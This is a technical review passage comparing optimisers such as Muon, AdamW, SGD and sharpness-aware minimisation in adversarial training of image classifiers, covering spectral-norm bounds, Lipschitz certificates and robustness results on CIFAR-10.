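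To compare this with Muon, we need a limit on the spectral norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is at most its largest entry times the square root of the number of entries. For a 512 × 4,608 matrix, the size of the widest reshaped convolutions in PreActResNet-18, that square root is 1,536. The derived ceilings at λ = 0.0005 are:

| Update rule | Limit on the update, per unit of η | Ceiling on the spectral norm |
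|---|---|---|
| Muon | spectral norm 1 | 2,000 |
| Muon with PyTorch's AdamW-matching scale | spectral norm 13.6 | 27,000 |
| Sign descent or Lion | 1 per entry | 3.1 million |
| AdamW | 7.27 per entry | 22 million |

Muon and AdamW both have a fixed ceiling, though Muon's is much lower. SGD has none, because its step grows with the gradient. Yet Yan and colleagues note that SGD often gives the smallest spectral norms, so the ceiling is a poor guide to the norms reached in training.

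AdamW's long-run limit on the weights is tighter than the single-step bound suggests. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) prove that Adam's updates cannot stay above 1 for long, although a single update can exceed 1. If full-batch AdamW converges with β₁ ≤ β₂ and a non-increasing learning rate whose sum is infinite, each weight ends at no more than 1/λ in absolute value. For a constant learning rate, they show that the weights stay within or near this limit during training if β₁ = β₂ or if ηλ is much smaller than 1 − β₂.

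They tested this on a two-layer transformer language model, trained on the full dataset at every step, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight stayed within the limit when β₁ = β₂ and when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. With the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, ηλ was larger than 1 − β₂ and the weights exceeded the limit. Xie and Li also expect large gradient noise to keep weights well below 1/λ, because it increases the denominator √V more than it increases M. Gradients in adversarial training are noisy, so AdamW's weights should also stay far below the limit there.

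A small V can enlarge an update relative to its gradient, but the update never exceeds 7.27η. This bound contradicts one explanation that Yan and colleagues suggest for why AdamW's spectral norms were largest on WideResNet-34-10, which is that V was close to zero in some directions and so amplified the updates without bound.

### Bounded steps without weight decay

Without decay, the derivation gives no ceiling. The spectral norm can then grow by η at every step, which adds up to about 14,500 over the schedule that Yan and colleagues use for convolutional networks. Steady growth also happens in practice. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, studied it in language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. (Lion is the first author's surname, and the paper is separate from the Lion optimiser.)

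They write the squared spectral norm of W as the squared length of its longest row times a factor that measures how much the rows overlap. Each row holds the weights of one output. For the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), both rows have squared length 5 and the overlap factor is 1.8, so the squared spectral norm is 5 × 1.8 = 9 and the spectral norm is 3.

In a 500-million-parameter model, the longest row and the spectral norm grew together throughout training, while the overlap factor rose briefly and then stayed level. When Lion and colleagues froze the row lengths at their starting values, the spectral norm stopped growing steadily, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that longer rows drive the growth. Their optimiser, Muown, trains row lengths with Adam and row directions with Muon. At 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 9.57, against 9.82 for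 the best stable Muon run (lower is better).

That best Muon run used no weight decay, so upward drift can occur alongside good performance on ordinary data. Lion and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks and left convolutional networks to future work.

### From layer norms to a robustness guarantee

Multiplying the ceilings of all the layers gives an upper limit on how far a perturbation can move the network's scores. Write P for this product. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it can change by up to √2 times as much as the whole vector of scores. Yan and colleagues therefore require, for each threat model with budget ε,

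margin > √2 · c · ε · P

where c converts the budget into Euclidean length. For CIFAR-10, c is √3072 = 55.4 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2 and ℓ1. With the usual budgets, c·ε is 1.74 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. A guarantee for all three threat models must cover the largest of them, so the margin has to exceed 17P.

The ℓ1 term is larger than necessary because it is calculated as if an attacker could put the whole budget of 12 into a single number, but numbers between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. The longest valid ℓ1 perturbation changes twelve numbers by 1 each and has Euclidean length √12 ≈ 3.5, which lowers the requirement to 4.9P.

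That correction is tiny next to P, which is about 10⁶⁰ with 18 layers at 2,200 each. The margins that Ruan and colleagues measured on ViT-S averaged about 3, so the condition does not hold for any image. Yan and colleagues call the theorem a structural statement, not a usable certificate.

Even with realistic norms in place of the ceilings, the bound is too large to guarantee robustness. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the product over 18 layers would be 262,144. Certifying an image with a margin of 10 against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5 requires a product of at most 14, an average of 1.16 per layer. Residual connections raise the bound further, because each block's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 1 plus that of its inner layers. Eight blocks whose inner layers have a constant of 1 give a factor of 2⁸ = 256.

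For convolutions, a bound on the reshaped matrix must also include a factor of up to 3 to account for overlapping patches. The theorem does not cover vision transformers. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so no product of weight norms can bound such a network's response to every input.

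### What normalisation layers do to the argument

The plain network in the theorem has no normalisation layers, but the networks in the experiments do. Batch normalisation, the type that residual networks normally use, rescales each output channel of a layer to a standard size and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Halving all the weights of a convolution that feeds directly into such a layer does not change the function the network computes, because the normalisation cancels the change in scale. As Xie and Li note, only the direction of the weights matters in front of a normalisation layer.

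In PreActResNet-18, this applies exactly to the first convolution of each block. The second convolution's output is added to the block's input, so its size relative to that input still matters. Dividing a first convolution's weights by 100 also divides the product of norms by 100, but the network remains just as easy to attack. Unless the bound includes the scaling in the normalisation layers, the product can fall below the true Lipschitz constant and so fail to be an upper bound.

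Weight size does affect how such a network trains. An update of fixed size changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones, so weight decay partly controls the effective learning rate. This effect is clear with Muon, whose updates have a nearly fixed size. An update of norm 0.1 is a large change to a matrix of norm 1 but a small one to a matrix of norm 50.

### Spectral norms, condition numbers and robustness

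The measurements on PreActResNet-18 do not fit the idea that smaller weights give more robustness. AdamW had the smallest spectral norms of the three optimisers but the lowest union robustness at the best checkpoint, 36.5% against 40.4% for SGD and 39.3% for Muon. On WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, AdamW had the largest norms.

The small norms may be due to small steps. AdamW's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the learning rate η. At the learning rate of 1.0 listed for convolutional networks, that step would give a 512 × 4,608 matrix an update with a spectral norm of at least 68, more than the largest norm in any of the nine runs. AdamW therefore almost certainly ran at a much lower learning rate than listed, and the comparison of norms mixes the effects of the update rule and the step size.

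Yan and colleagues found that the optimisers differed more clearly in condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. They measured its average across the layers of PreActResNet-18 every five epochs. It stayed near 5 throughout training with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 within the first 30 epochs with AdamW. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance among singular values matters more for robustness than their overall size.

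One reason to expect this is that, for a square matrix with no zero singular values, the relative change in a layer's output is at most the condition number times the relative change in its input. A perturbation of 1% of the input's length could change the output by up to 5% in one case and 50% in the other. The worst case occurs when the input lies along the direction that the layer stretches least and the perturbation along the one it stretches most. The 2018 paper *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* already proposed lowering the condition number to make networks more robust, by adding a penalty that pushes each layer's normalised weight matrix towards an orthogonal one.

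The evidence for this mechanism in adversarial training is still thin. The measurements compare three optimisers on one architecture, and the network trained with AdamW was more than 11 points less accurate on clean images, so it may have trained badly. Normalisation also makes the condition number harder to interpret. Multiplying one row of an identity matrix by 10 raises its condition number from 1 to 10, but a batch normalisation layer directly after it would cancel the change. A more convincing test would vary the condition number while keeping the optimiser fixed.

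### Constraining the weights directly

Training can also enforce a limit on the weights at every step instead of relying on weight decay. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same fraction. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by its largest singular value. Their method, spectral soft cap, shrinks large singular values and leaves small ones almost unchanged.

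The soft cap replaces each singular value s by s − αs³, then adds α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while a value of 0.1 changes by only 0.0003%. Like Newton–Schulz, the method needs only matrix multiplications. Since a Muon update adds at most a known amount to the spectral norm, Newhouse and colleagues can compute the smallest α that removes this amount, and they prove that the norm then never exceeds the chosen limit. They give no such guarantee for AdamW because they have no comparable control over the spectral norm of its updates.

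They trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. In both settings, Muon reached lower validation loss at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. On CIFAR-10 with Muon, spectral normalisation and both versions of the spectral cap came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of plain weight decay, and the other methods came within 4 points.

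Newhouse and colleagues then attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ2 perturbations, using 2,000 test images. One was trained with Muon and the soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the other was trained with AdamW and weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, and neither was adversarially trained. As the perturbations grew, the Muon network's accuracy fell more slowly.

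These bounds use a norm that divides Euclidean length by the square root of the number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, they convert to Euclidean bounds of 0.87 for the constrained network and 435 for the other. If the pixels enter the network without rescaling, a guarantee at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires margins above 0.61 and 307, respectively. Real images could meet the first condition, but not the one that follows from Muon's weight decay ceiling.

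The comparison changed both the optimiser and the constraint, so it does not show how much each contributed. The clean accuracy of 45% is also low. For comparison, the PreActResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues trained adversarially with Muon, using only ℓ∞ attacks, kept 58.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5.

Strict limits also reduce the accuracy of larger models. Newhouse and colleagues trained a 145-million-parameter language model with a Lipschitz bound below 10, and it predicted 21% of the next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. A model that matched the baseline had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Its largest internal activation on a test batch was only 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, so its actual behaviour was far less extreme than the bound implies.

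Other work limits the spread of the singular values and tests the resulting networks under attack. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) studies networks that store each weight matrix as a product of smaller factors, W = USVᵀ, to save computation. Such networks can be less robust than full ones, which the paper attributes to singular values that grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. It proposes a training algorithm that keeps the condition number small.

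*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes S, the small middle matrix in the factorisation W = USVᵀ, towards a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. If U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, S has the same singular values as W, so the penalty controls the whole layer. With LoRA, a common low-rank method that does not keep U and V in this form, the same penalty led to much lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The attack was a single-step ℓ2 version of the fast gradient sign method, which is much weaker than AutoAttack.

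*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) penalises the spectral norms of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The penalty increased the ℓ2 distance from test images to their nearest adversarial examples, and in some experiments it also raised clean accuracy. The paper calls for a full comparison with adversarial training in both robustness and running time. A useful experiment on optimisers would add a spectral cap to adversarial training with Muon and with AdamW, tuning each separately. If AdamW then matched Muon's robustness, control of the weights would explain much of the gap between them.

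## Sharpness-aware training compared and combined with Muon

Muon changes how the optimiser uses a gradient, while sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the weights at which training computes it. SAM first shifts the weights to increase the loss and takes the gradient there, which steers training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In Yan and colleagues' adversarial training runs, SAM gave higher union robustness than Muon in six of eight comparisons, and it took about 12% longer in the one setting they timed.

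### One SAM step

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the ordinary training loss L(w) with the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ]

Here v is a perturbation of all the network's weights and ‖v‖ is its Euclidean length. SAM approximates the inner maximum with a single uphill step:

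1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w.
2. Move uphill to w + v, where v = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v.
4. Return to w and pass the second gradient to an ordinary optimiser such as SGD.

The loss 5w₁² + 0.5w₂² curves ten times as strongly along the first weight as along the second. At the weights (0.05, 0.05), its gradient is (0.5, 0.05). With ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues recommend as a default, SAM's uphill step leads to about (0.100, 0.055), where the gradient is (1.00, 0.055). SAM therefore doubles the gradient in the sharp direction but raises it by only 10% in the flat one.

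For small ρ, the worst-case loss is approximately L + ρ‖g‖, so SAM penalises weights at which the loss is steep. Zhong and colleagues generalise this to perturbations measured in other norms, where the penalty is ρ times the dual norm of the gradient. The term ε‖w‖\* in a linear classifier's worst-case margin arises in the same way, except that the perturbation is applied to pixels instead of weights.

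In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, SAM lowered a WideResNet's test error from 3.5% to 2.7%. Each SAM step needs two backward passes, so Foret and colleagues let the SGD baseline train for up to twice as many epochs.

### Perturbing images and weights together

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) built the same idea into adversarial training in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, about six months before SAM appeared. They began with the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. A PreActResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs reached 84% on the training images but only 43% on the test images. They measured how fast the adversarial loss rose as they moved the weights in random directions, rerunning the attack at each new point to keep the measurement accurate. The loss became sharper as the gap widened, and training methods with smaller gaps had flatter losses.

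Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) first attacks the images with ten steps of PGD. It then perturbs the weights to increase the loss on the attacked images, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original weights. Each image gets its own perturbation, but the whole batch shares one weight perturbation.

AWP limits the perturbation of each layer to a fraction γ of the norm of that layer's weights, whereas SAM uses one radius ρ for the whole network. The relative limit matters because a ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold. After that rescaling, a perturbation of fixed size ρ would be small relative to the first layer's weights and large relative to the second's.

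AWP with γ = 0.005 raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 from 52.60% to 54.04%. The gain was larger, from 53.08% to 56.17%, with TRADES, a version of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness. Random weight perturbations of the same size had almost no effect. They flattened the loss only when their norm was more than half that of the weights, which made the network hard to train.

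A flat loss alone does not make a network robust. At γ = 0.02, AWP gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, but robust accuracy fell on both. Stopping early also gave a very flat loss but not the best test robustness, because the network had not yet learned to withstand attacks on its training images.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) confirms that large weight perturbations lower robustness, and suggests that the network has to use capacity to resist them. It attributes AWP's gain mainly to less robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. Wu, Xia and Wang's results on PreActResNet-18 are broadly consistent with this, with a gain of about 10 points at the last checkpoint. But AWP also raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from 52.79% to 55.39% under 20-step PGD, so it does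 more than prevent the late fall.

### Does a flat loss protect against attacks on images?

SAM and adversarial training solve similar min-max problems, but SAM perturbs the weights and adversarial training perturbs the images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) call this a duality in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* and illustrate it with a single layer that computes Wx. Changing the input by δ shifts the output by Wδ, and changing the weights by V shifts it by Vx. Later layers that tolerate one kind of shift should also tolerate the other to some extent.

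For a single image x and a fully connected first layer with weights W, the weight change V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² shifts the layer's output by exactly Wδ, the same shift that the input perturbation δ causes. The size of V is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. However, SAM chooses one V for a whole batch, while an attacker chooses a separate δ for every image, so low loss under SAM's perturbation does not guarantee low loss under an attack.

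Zhang and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier with two kinds of input. One reliable feature matches the label with probability p, and small attacks cannot flip it. Each of n weak features is noisy, with a mean of only a in the direction of the label. They calculate the ratio of the weight on the reliable feature to the total weight on the weak ones. Ordinary training gives a ratio of ln(p/(1 − p))/(2na). Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget ε below a multiplies this ratio by a/(a − ε), while SAM with a small radius ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With a = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the ratio and SAM raises it by 0.17%.

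Their experiments show a larger effect than this model implies, though still much smaller than the effect of adversarial training. The table gives results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with SAM applied to clean images. Robustness is measured using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 0.5.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, small ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 |
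| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training with AWP | 89.7 | 86.3 |

SAM closes 38% of the robustness gap between SGD and adversarial training and keeps its clean accuracy. That makes it useful when clean accuracy matters most, but it is not a substitute for adversarial training.

### SAM against Muon in adversarial training

Yan and colleagues used SAM as the outer optimiser, with ρ = 0.05, on WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B. The table compares the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives SAM's figure first, then Muon's. "Training norm" is robust accuracy against the type of attack used in training.

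| Network | Attacks in training | Clean | Training norm | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | ℓ1 + ℓ∞ | 78.75 / 73.27 | – | 40.64 / 37.89 |
| | ℓ∞ | 80.53 / 83.16 | 46.08 / 46.71 | 10.43 / 4.88 |
| | ℓ1 | 83.93 / 78.81 | 57.57 / 53.56 | 24.86 / 24.89 |
| | ℓ2 | 87.95 / 89.97 | 67.50 / 68.16 | 24.23 / 21.63 |
| ViT-B | ℓ1 + ℓ∞ | 56.48 / 61.53 | – | 28.04 / 27.03 |
| | ℓ∞ | 51.70 / 60.66 | 28.08 / 30.36 | 23.44 / 25.73 |
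| | ℓ1 | 66.03 / 58.58 | 46.24 / 40.93 | 24.65 / 21.15 |
| | ℓ2 | 75.30 / 58.49 | 55.97 / 41.01 | 24.57 / 17.62 |

On WideResNet-34-10, SAM's clearest lead over Muon is 2.75 points of union robustness, after training on both norms. After training on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 alone, Muon leads by less than 0.7 points in robustness to the norm used in training. Differences that small could be due to chance, as there is no measure of variation between runs.

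On ViT-B, SAM beats Muon after ℓ2 training by 15 points under ℓ2 attack and 17 points on clean images. After ℓ∞ training, Muon beats SAM by 2.28 points under ℓ∞ attack and 9 points on clean images. After joint training, SAM's union score is one point higher because SAM is slightly better under ℓ∞, the hardest of the three attacks, but Muon is about 3 points better under both ℓ2 and ℓ1.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a flat loss. SAM needs a base optimiser for its final step, and Yan and colleagues do not name the one they used. If it was SGD, the SAM and Muon runs differ in both the update rule and the weight perturbation. Plain SGD reached 37.74% union robustness on WideResNet-34-10 with joint training, almost the same as Muon, so the weight perturbation could account for SAM's whole lead there. Yan and colleagues did not test Muon with the same perturbation, which would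 answer the question.

The effect of the radius is also uncertain, because they tested SAM only at 0.05. Zhang and colleagues found that robustness in ordinary training generally rose with the radius, up to at least 0.4, but AWP's results show that this trend must reverse at some point in adversarial training.

### Why the second backward pass is cheap here

For ℓ2 training on WideResNet-34-10, SAM took 67,741 seconds and Muon 60,415, a difference of about two hours on a run of almost 17 hours. SAM roughly doubles the computation per step in ordinary training, but it adds proportionally less here because each adversarial training step already includes ten gradient computations for the attack.

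A rough count of the arithmetic comes close to the measured figure. Running the network forward, carrying gradients back to the pixels and computing the weight gradients each take about the same amount of arithmetic, or one unit. An attack step needs the first two, so ten steps take 20 units, and the gradient for the weight update takes 3 more. SAM adds another 3 units to these 23, an increase of 13%. Muon's matrix multiplications slightly narrow the difference in computation between the two optimisers.

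This count assumes that SAM reuses the attacked images at the perturbed weights. Repeating the attack there would nearly double the training time, so the measured increase of 12% implies that Yan and colleagues did not repeat it. Wu, Xia and Wang, who also attack the images once per step by default, report that AWP adds about 8%.

### Applying SAM to a few transformer layers

In *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that applying SAM to a whole vision transformer makes an already difficult optimisation problem harder. Their method starts with ordinary adversarial training. It then selects the roughly 5% of layers most prone to overfitting, freezes the others and trains the selected layers with SAM on attacked images. It reselects the layers every ten epochs.

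Each layer's selection score is the amount by which the adversarial loss could rise if only that layer's weights moved by ρ. To first order, this is proportional to the length of the layer's gradient, so one backward pass scores every layer. This approximation ignores curvature, so a long gradient may mean that the layer lies in a sharp region or only that it needs more training.

Gopal and colleagues trained with 20-step PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. They repeated each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest accuracy. These are their CIFAR-10 results. DeiT-Ti is a smaller version of DeiT-S.

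| Network | AutoAttack, SGD | AutoAttack, SAM on all layers | AutoAttack, SAFER | 20-step PGD, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62 | 45.12 | 50.12 | 68.50 |
| DeiT-S | 47.10 | 46.55 | 51.58 | 70.26 |
| ViT-S | 46.37 | 48.11 | 50.12 | 68.89 |
| ViT-B | 49.06 | 51.84 | 53.51 | 71.95 |
| Swin-S | 44.88 | 47.25 | 50.10 | 52.00 |

Under AutoAttack, SAFER beats SGD by 3.8 to 6.5 points and SAM applied to all layers by 1.7 to 5.0 points. Clean accuracy also rises. On ViT-B, for example, it goes from 83.16% with SGD to 86.12% with SAFER.

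The PGD scores are much less trustworthy. On ViT-B, the SAFER network scores 18 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with a 4-point difference for the SGD network, so PGD probably misses many successful attacks on the SAFER network. A few other entries have the opposite problem. For example, a ConViT-S trained with SAM scores 38.65% under PGD and 45.02% under AutoAttack, which is implausible because AutoAttack should be the stronger test.

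SAFER's choice of layers seems to matter. With randomly chosen layers, AutoAttack accuracy on DeiT-Ti fell from 50.12% to 45.38%, about the same as with SAM on all layers. The main comparisons do not include plain SGD on the layers that SAFER selects, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from SAM and how much from freezing the rest of the network. An epoch on DeiT-Ti took 298 seconds with SAFER and 290 with SGD, because the 20-step attack takes up most of the time.

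### Combining SAM with Muon

A SAM step requires a choice of norm for both the uphill perturbation and the downhill update. Zhong and colleagues varied the two separately. Their spectral perturbation replaces each matrix's gradient G with an approximation to its orthogonalised form UVᵀ, as Muon would without momentum, and scales it by ρ. Every layer receives the full radius, and biases and other non-matrix weights get a Euclidean perturbation with a separate radius.

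If G has singular values 3 and 0.3, a Euclidean perturbation of length ρ has singular values of about 0.995ρ and 0.1ρ. The exact spectral perturbation has both singular values equal to ρ, so it perturbs the layer's weak directions as much as its strong ones.

They trained ViT-S for 300 epochs and ResNet-50 for 120 epochs on ImageNet. The runs without Muon used AdamW on ViT-S and SGD on ResNet-50. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay without SAM, then kept those values while tuning the radii. The table gives accuracy on clean validation images, averaged over three runs.

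| Uphill perturbation | Outer optimiser | ViT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AdamW or SGD | 74.26 | 77.35 |
| None | Muon | 74.95 | 77.05 |
| Euclidean | AdamW or SGD | 79.17 | 77.99 |
| Euclidean | Muon | 79.97 | 77.84 |
| Spectral | AdamW or SGD | 78.71 | 77.77 |
| Spectral | Muon | 80.23 | 78.55 |

SAM with a Euclidean perturbation helps Muon about as much as it helps AdamW or SGD. A spectral perturbation helps Muon more. On ViT-S it adds 5.28 points with Muon and 4.45 with AdamW, and on ResNet-50 it adds 1.50 points with Muon and 0.42 with SGD. With Muon on ViT-S, the spectral perturbation beats the Euclidean one by only 0.26 points, so most of the gain there comes from using SAM at all.

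A further test on ResNet-50 separated the effect of the norm from that of giving each layer its own perturbation budget. With Muon as the outer optimiser and a Euclidean perturbation of fixed size in every layer, accuracy was 77.49%, below the 77.84% of ordinary SAM. The spectral norm, not the layer-by-layer budget, therefore explains the higher score. Zhong and colleagues do not know why the two spectral steps work well together, but they suggest that Muon may preserve more of the network's capacity under a spectral perturbation, since it kept the weights and features spread over more directions in their CIFAR-100 experiments.

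These experiments all use ordinary training, and none tests the models on adversarial inputs. "Robustness" in the paper's title refers to changes in the weights. The closest test uses ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. With ViT-S, the best combination scored 42.18% and Euclidean SAM with Muon scored 41.68%, a difference within the variation between runs. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) combines the methods differently, using momentum to guide the perturbation.

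Momentum could matter more in adversarial training, where gradients are noisier. Zhong and colleagues' spectral perturbation orthogonalises the current batch's gradient without first averaging it with earlier gradients. Li and colleagues found that orthogonalising before averaging worked worse for Muon's own updates, and the perturbation may have the same weakness on attacked images.

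## Results on convolutional networks

Momentum SGD was the usual outer optimiser for adversarial training on convolutional networks long before Muon existed. In 2020, Pang and colleagues reviewed the implementations of tens of adversarial training methods and found that most used it. They also measured the effect of replacing it with Adam or AdamW, and their results are a useful comparison for the later experiments with Muon.

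### SGD against Adam

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each run lasted 110 epochs, with batches of 128 images and a default weight decay of 0.0005. They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. The initial learning rate was 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam and AdamW.

| Optimiser | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
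|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 82.52 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| Adam | 83.20 | 44.04 | 81.00 | 46.52 |
| AdamW | 81.68 | 42.39 | 80.72 | 45.79 |

Switching from SGD to Adam or AdamW lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 to 6.4 points. This drop was not always visible in clean accuracy, which on ResNet-18 was slightly higher with Adam than with SGD. Three variants of SGD, one with Nesterov momentum and two that subtract the mean from the gradient before each step, all scored within 0.6 points of plain SGD under AutoAttack.

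Pang and colleagues limit their conclusion to schedules that cut the learning rate in steps. They also report only one learning rate for Adam and AdamW, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that SGD's advantage over adaptive optimisers was more than twice as large as Pang and colleagues had measured. Their network, DS-Net, runs four kinds of convolutional block in parallel at each stage and learns how much weight to give each. With SGD it reached 54.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 41.12% for Adadelta, 40.76% for Adam, 39.28% for Adagrad and 37.46% for RMSProp, all of which scale each weight's step by its past gradients. Du and colleagues give no learning rates for those four runs, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

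*Generalist++* (2025) presents a method that trains separate learners on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks. Using Adam for either adversarial learner noticeably lowered robustness. Using it only for the clean-image learner gave the highest clean accuracy and left robustness about the same. These results support the earlier finding, but Adam's initial learning rate was again 0.0001, so they don't show whether a different rate would change it.

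### The effect of weight decay and learning rate

Changing the weight decay can also lower robust accuracy by six points. With SGD, Pang and colleagues tried the three values most common in published work, and Du and colleagues tried five values on DS-Net. The table gives their results.

| Weight decay | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-20, AutoAttack | DS-Net, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
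| 0.0001 | 46.43 | 47.58 | – |
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 49.03 | – |
| 0.0003 | – | – | 48.28 |
| 0.0004 | – | – | 49.69 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.26 | 54.14 |
| 0.0006 | – | – | 52.67 |
| 0.0007 | – | – | 49.69 |

On WideResNet-34-10, SGD with a weight decay of 0.0001 is about as robust as Adam with the default settings. Accuracy under ten-step PGD drops from 56.60% to 49.45%, while clean accuracy stays between 85.87% and 86.14%, so tuning on clean images would not reveal the drop. On DS-Net, changing the weight decay by 0.0001 lowers robust accuracy by 4.5 points in one direction and 1.5 in the other.

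With a small weight decay, the networks learned faster at first, but their robust accuracy began to fall earlier. Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before that fall. Clean accuracy then matched that of the run with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower.

The learning rate has an effect of similar size. With batches of 512 images, WideResNet-34-10 reached 50.17% accuracy under ten-step PGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and 55.49% at 0.4. The higher rate follows the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Raising the learning rate or the attack budget gradually at the start of training changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

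Chance explains little of this. When Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 five times with TRADES, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was only 0.10 points.

These results also complicate the comparison between SGD and AdamW, because the same weight decay coefficient has very different effects in the two optimisers. With a coefficient of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD's weight decay, accumulated through momentum, would by itself shrink the weights by 0.05% per step, or 18% over an epoch of 391 steps. With the same coefficient and a learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW's decoupled decay would shrink them by only 0.000005% per step, or 0.2% over the 100 epochs before the first learning-rate cut.

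If Pang and colleagues kept the default coefficient for AdamW, as their set-up implies, their AdamW networks trained with almost no weight decay. SGD lost nearly six points when its decay was a fifth of the default. Some of AdamW's 6.4-point deficit on WideResNet-34-10 may therefore come from the weak decay rather than from how AdamW scales its updates. An AdamW run with a coefficient hundreds of times larger would help separate the two effects, but Pang and colleagues do not report one.

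### Muon on three networks

Yan and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-34-20 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, AdamW and Muon. They repeated this for training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and on the alternating ℓ∞ + ℓ1 mix, for a total of 36 runs of 100 epochs each.

The table gives results at the best checkpoint. For single-norm training, it shows robust accuracy against the attack used in training. For the mix, it shows union robustness.

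| Network | Attacks in training | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 45.81 | 39.64 | 43.86 |
| | ℓ1 | 53.05 | 49.62 | 51.71 |
| | ℓ2 | 65.53 | 58.84 | 64.09 |
| | ℓ∞ + ℓ1 | 40.37 | 36.53 | 39.27 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ℓ∞ | 44.11 | 42.47 | 46.71 |
| | ℓ1 | 33.27 | 46.03 | 53.56 |
| | ℓ2 | 54.04 | 51.93 | 68.16 |
| | ℓ∞ + ℓ1 | 37.74 | 37.15 | 37.89 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | ℓ∞ | 41.12 | 42.59 | 46.58 |
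| | ℓ1 | 37.74 | 47.44 | 60.19 |
| | ℓ2 | 64.29 | 61.20 | 70.14 |
| | ℓ∞ + ℓ1 | 36.51 | 34.65 | 39.15 |

Muon beats AdamW in all twelve rows, by 0.7 to 16 points. It trails SGD by one to two points in every row on the smaller PreActResNet-18, but leads SGD by 0.15 to 22 points in every row on the two wide networks. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon matches or beats SGD on large convolutional networks.

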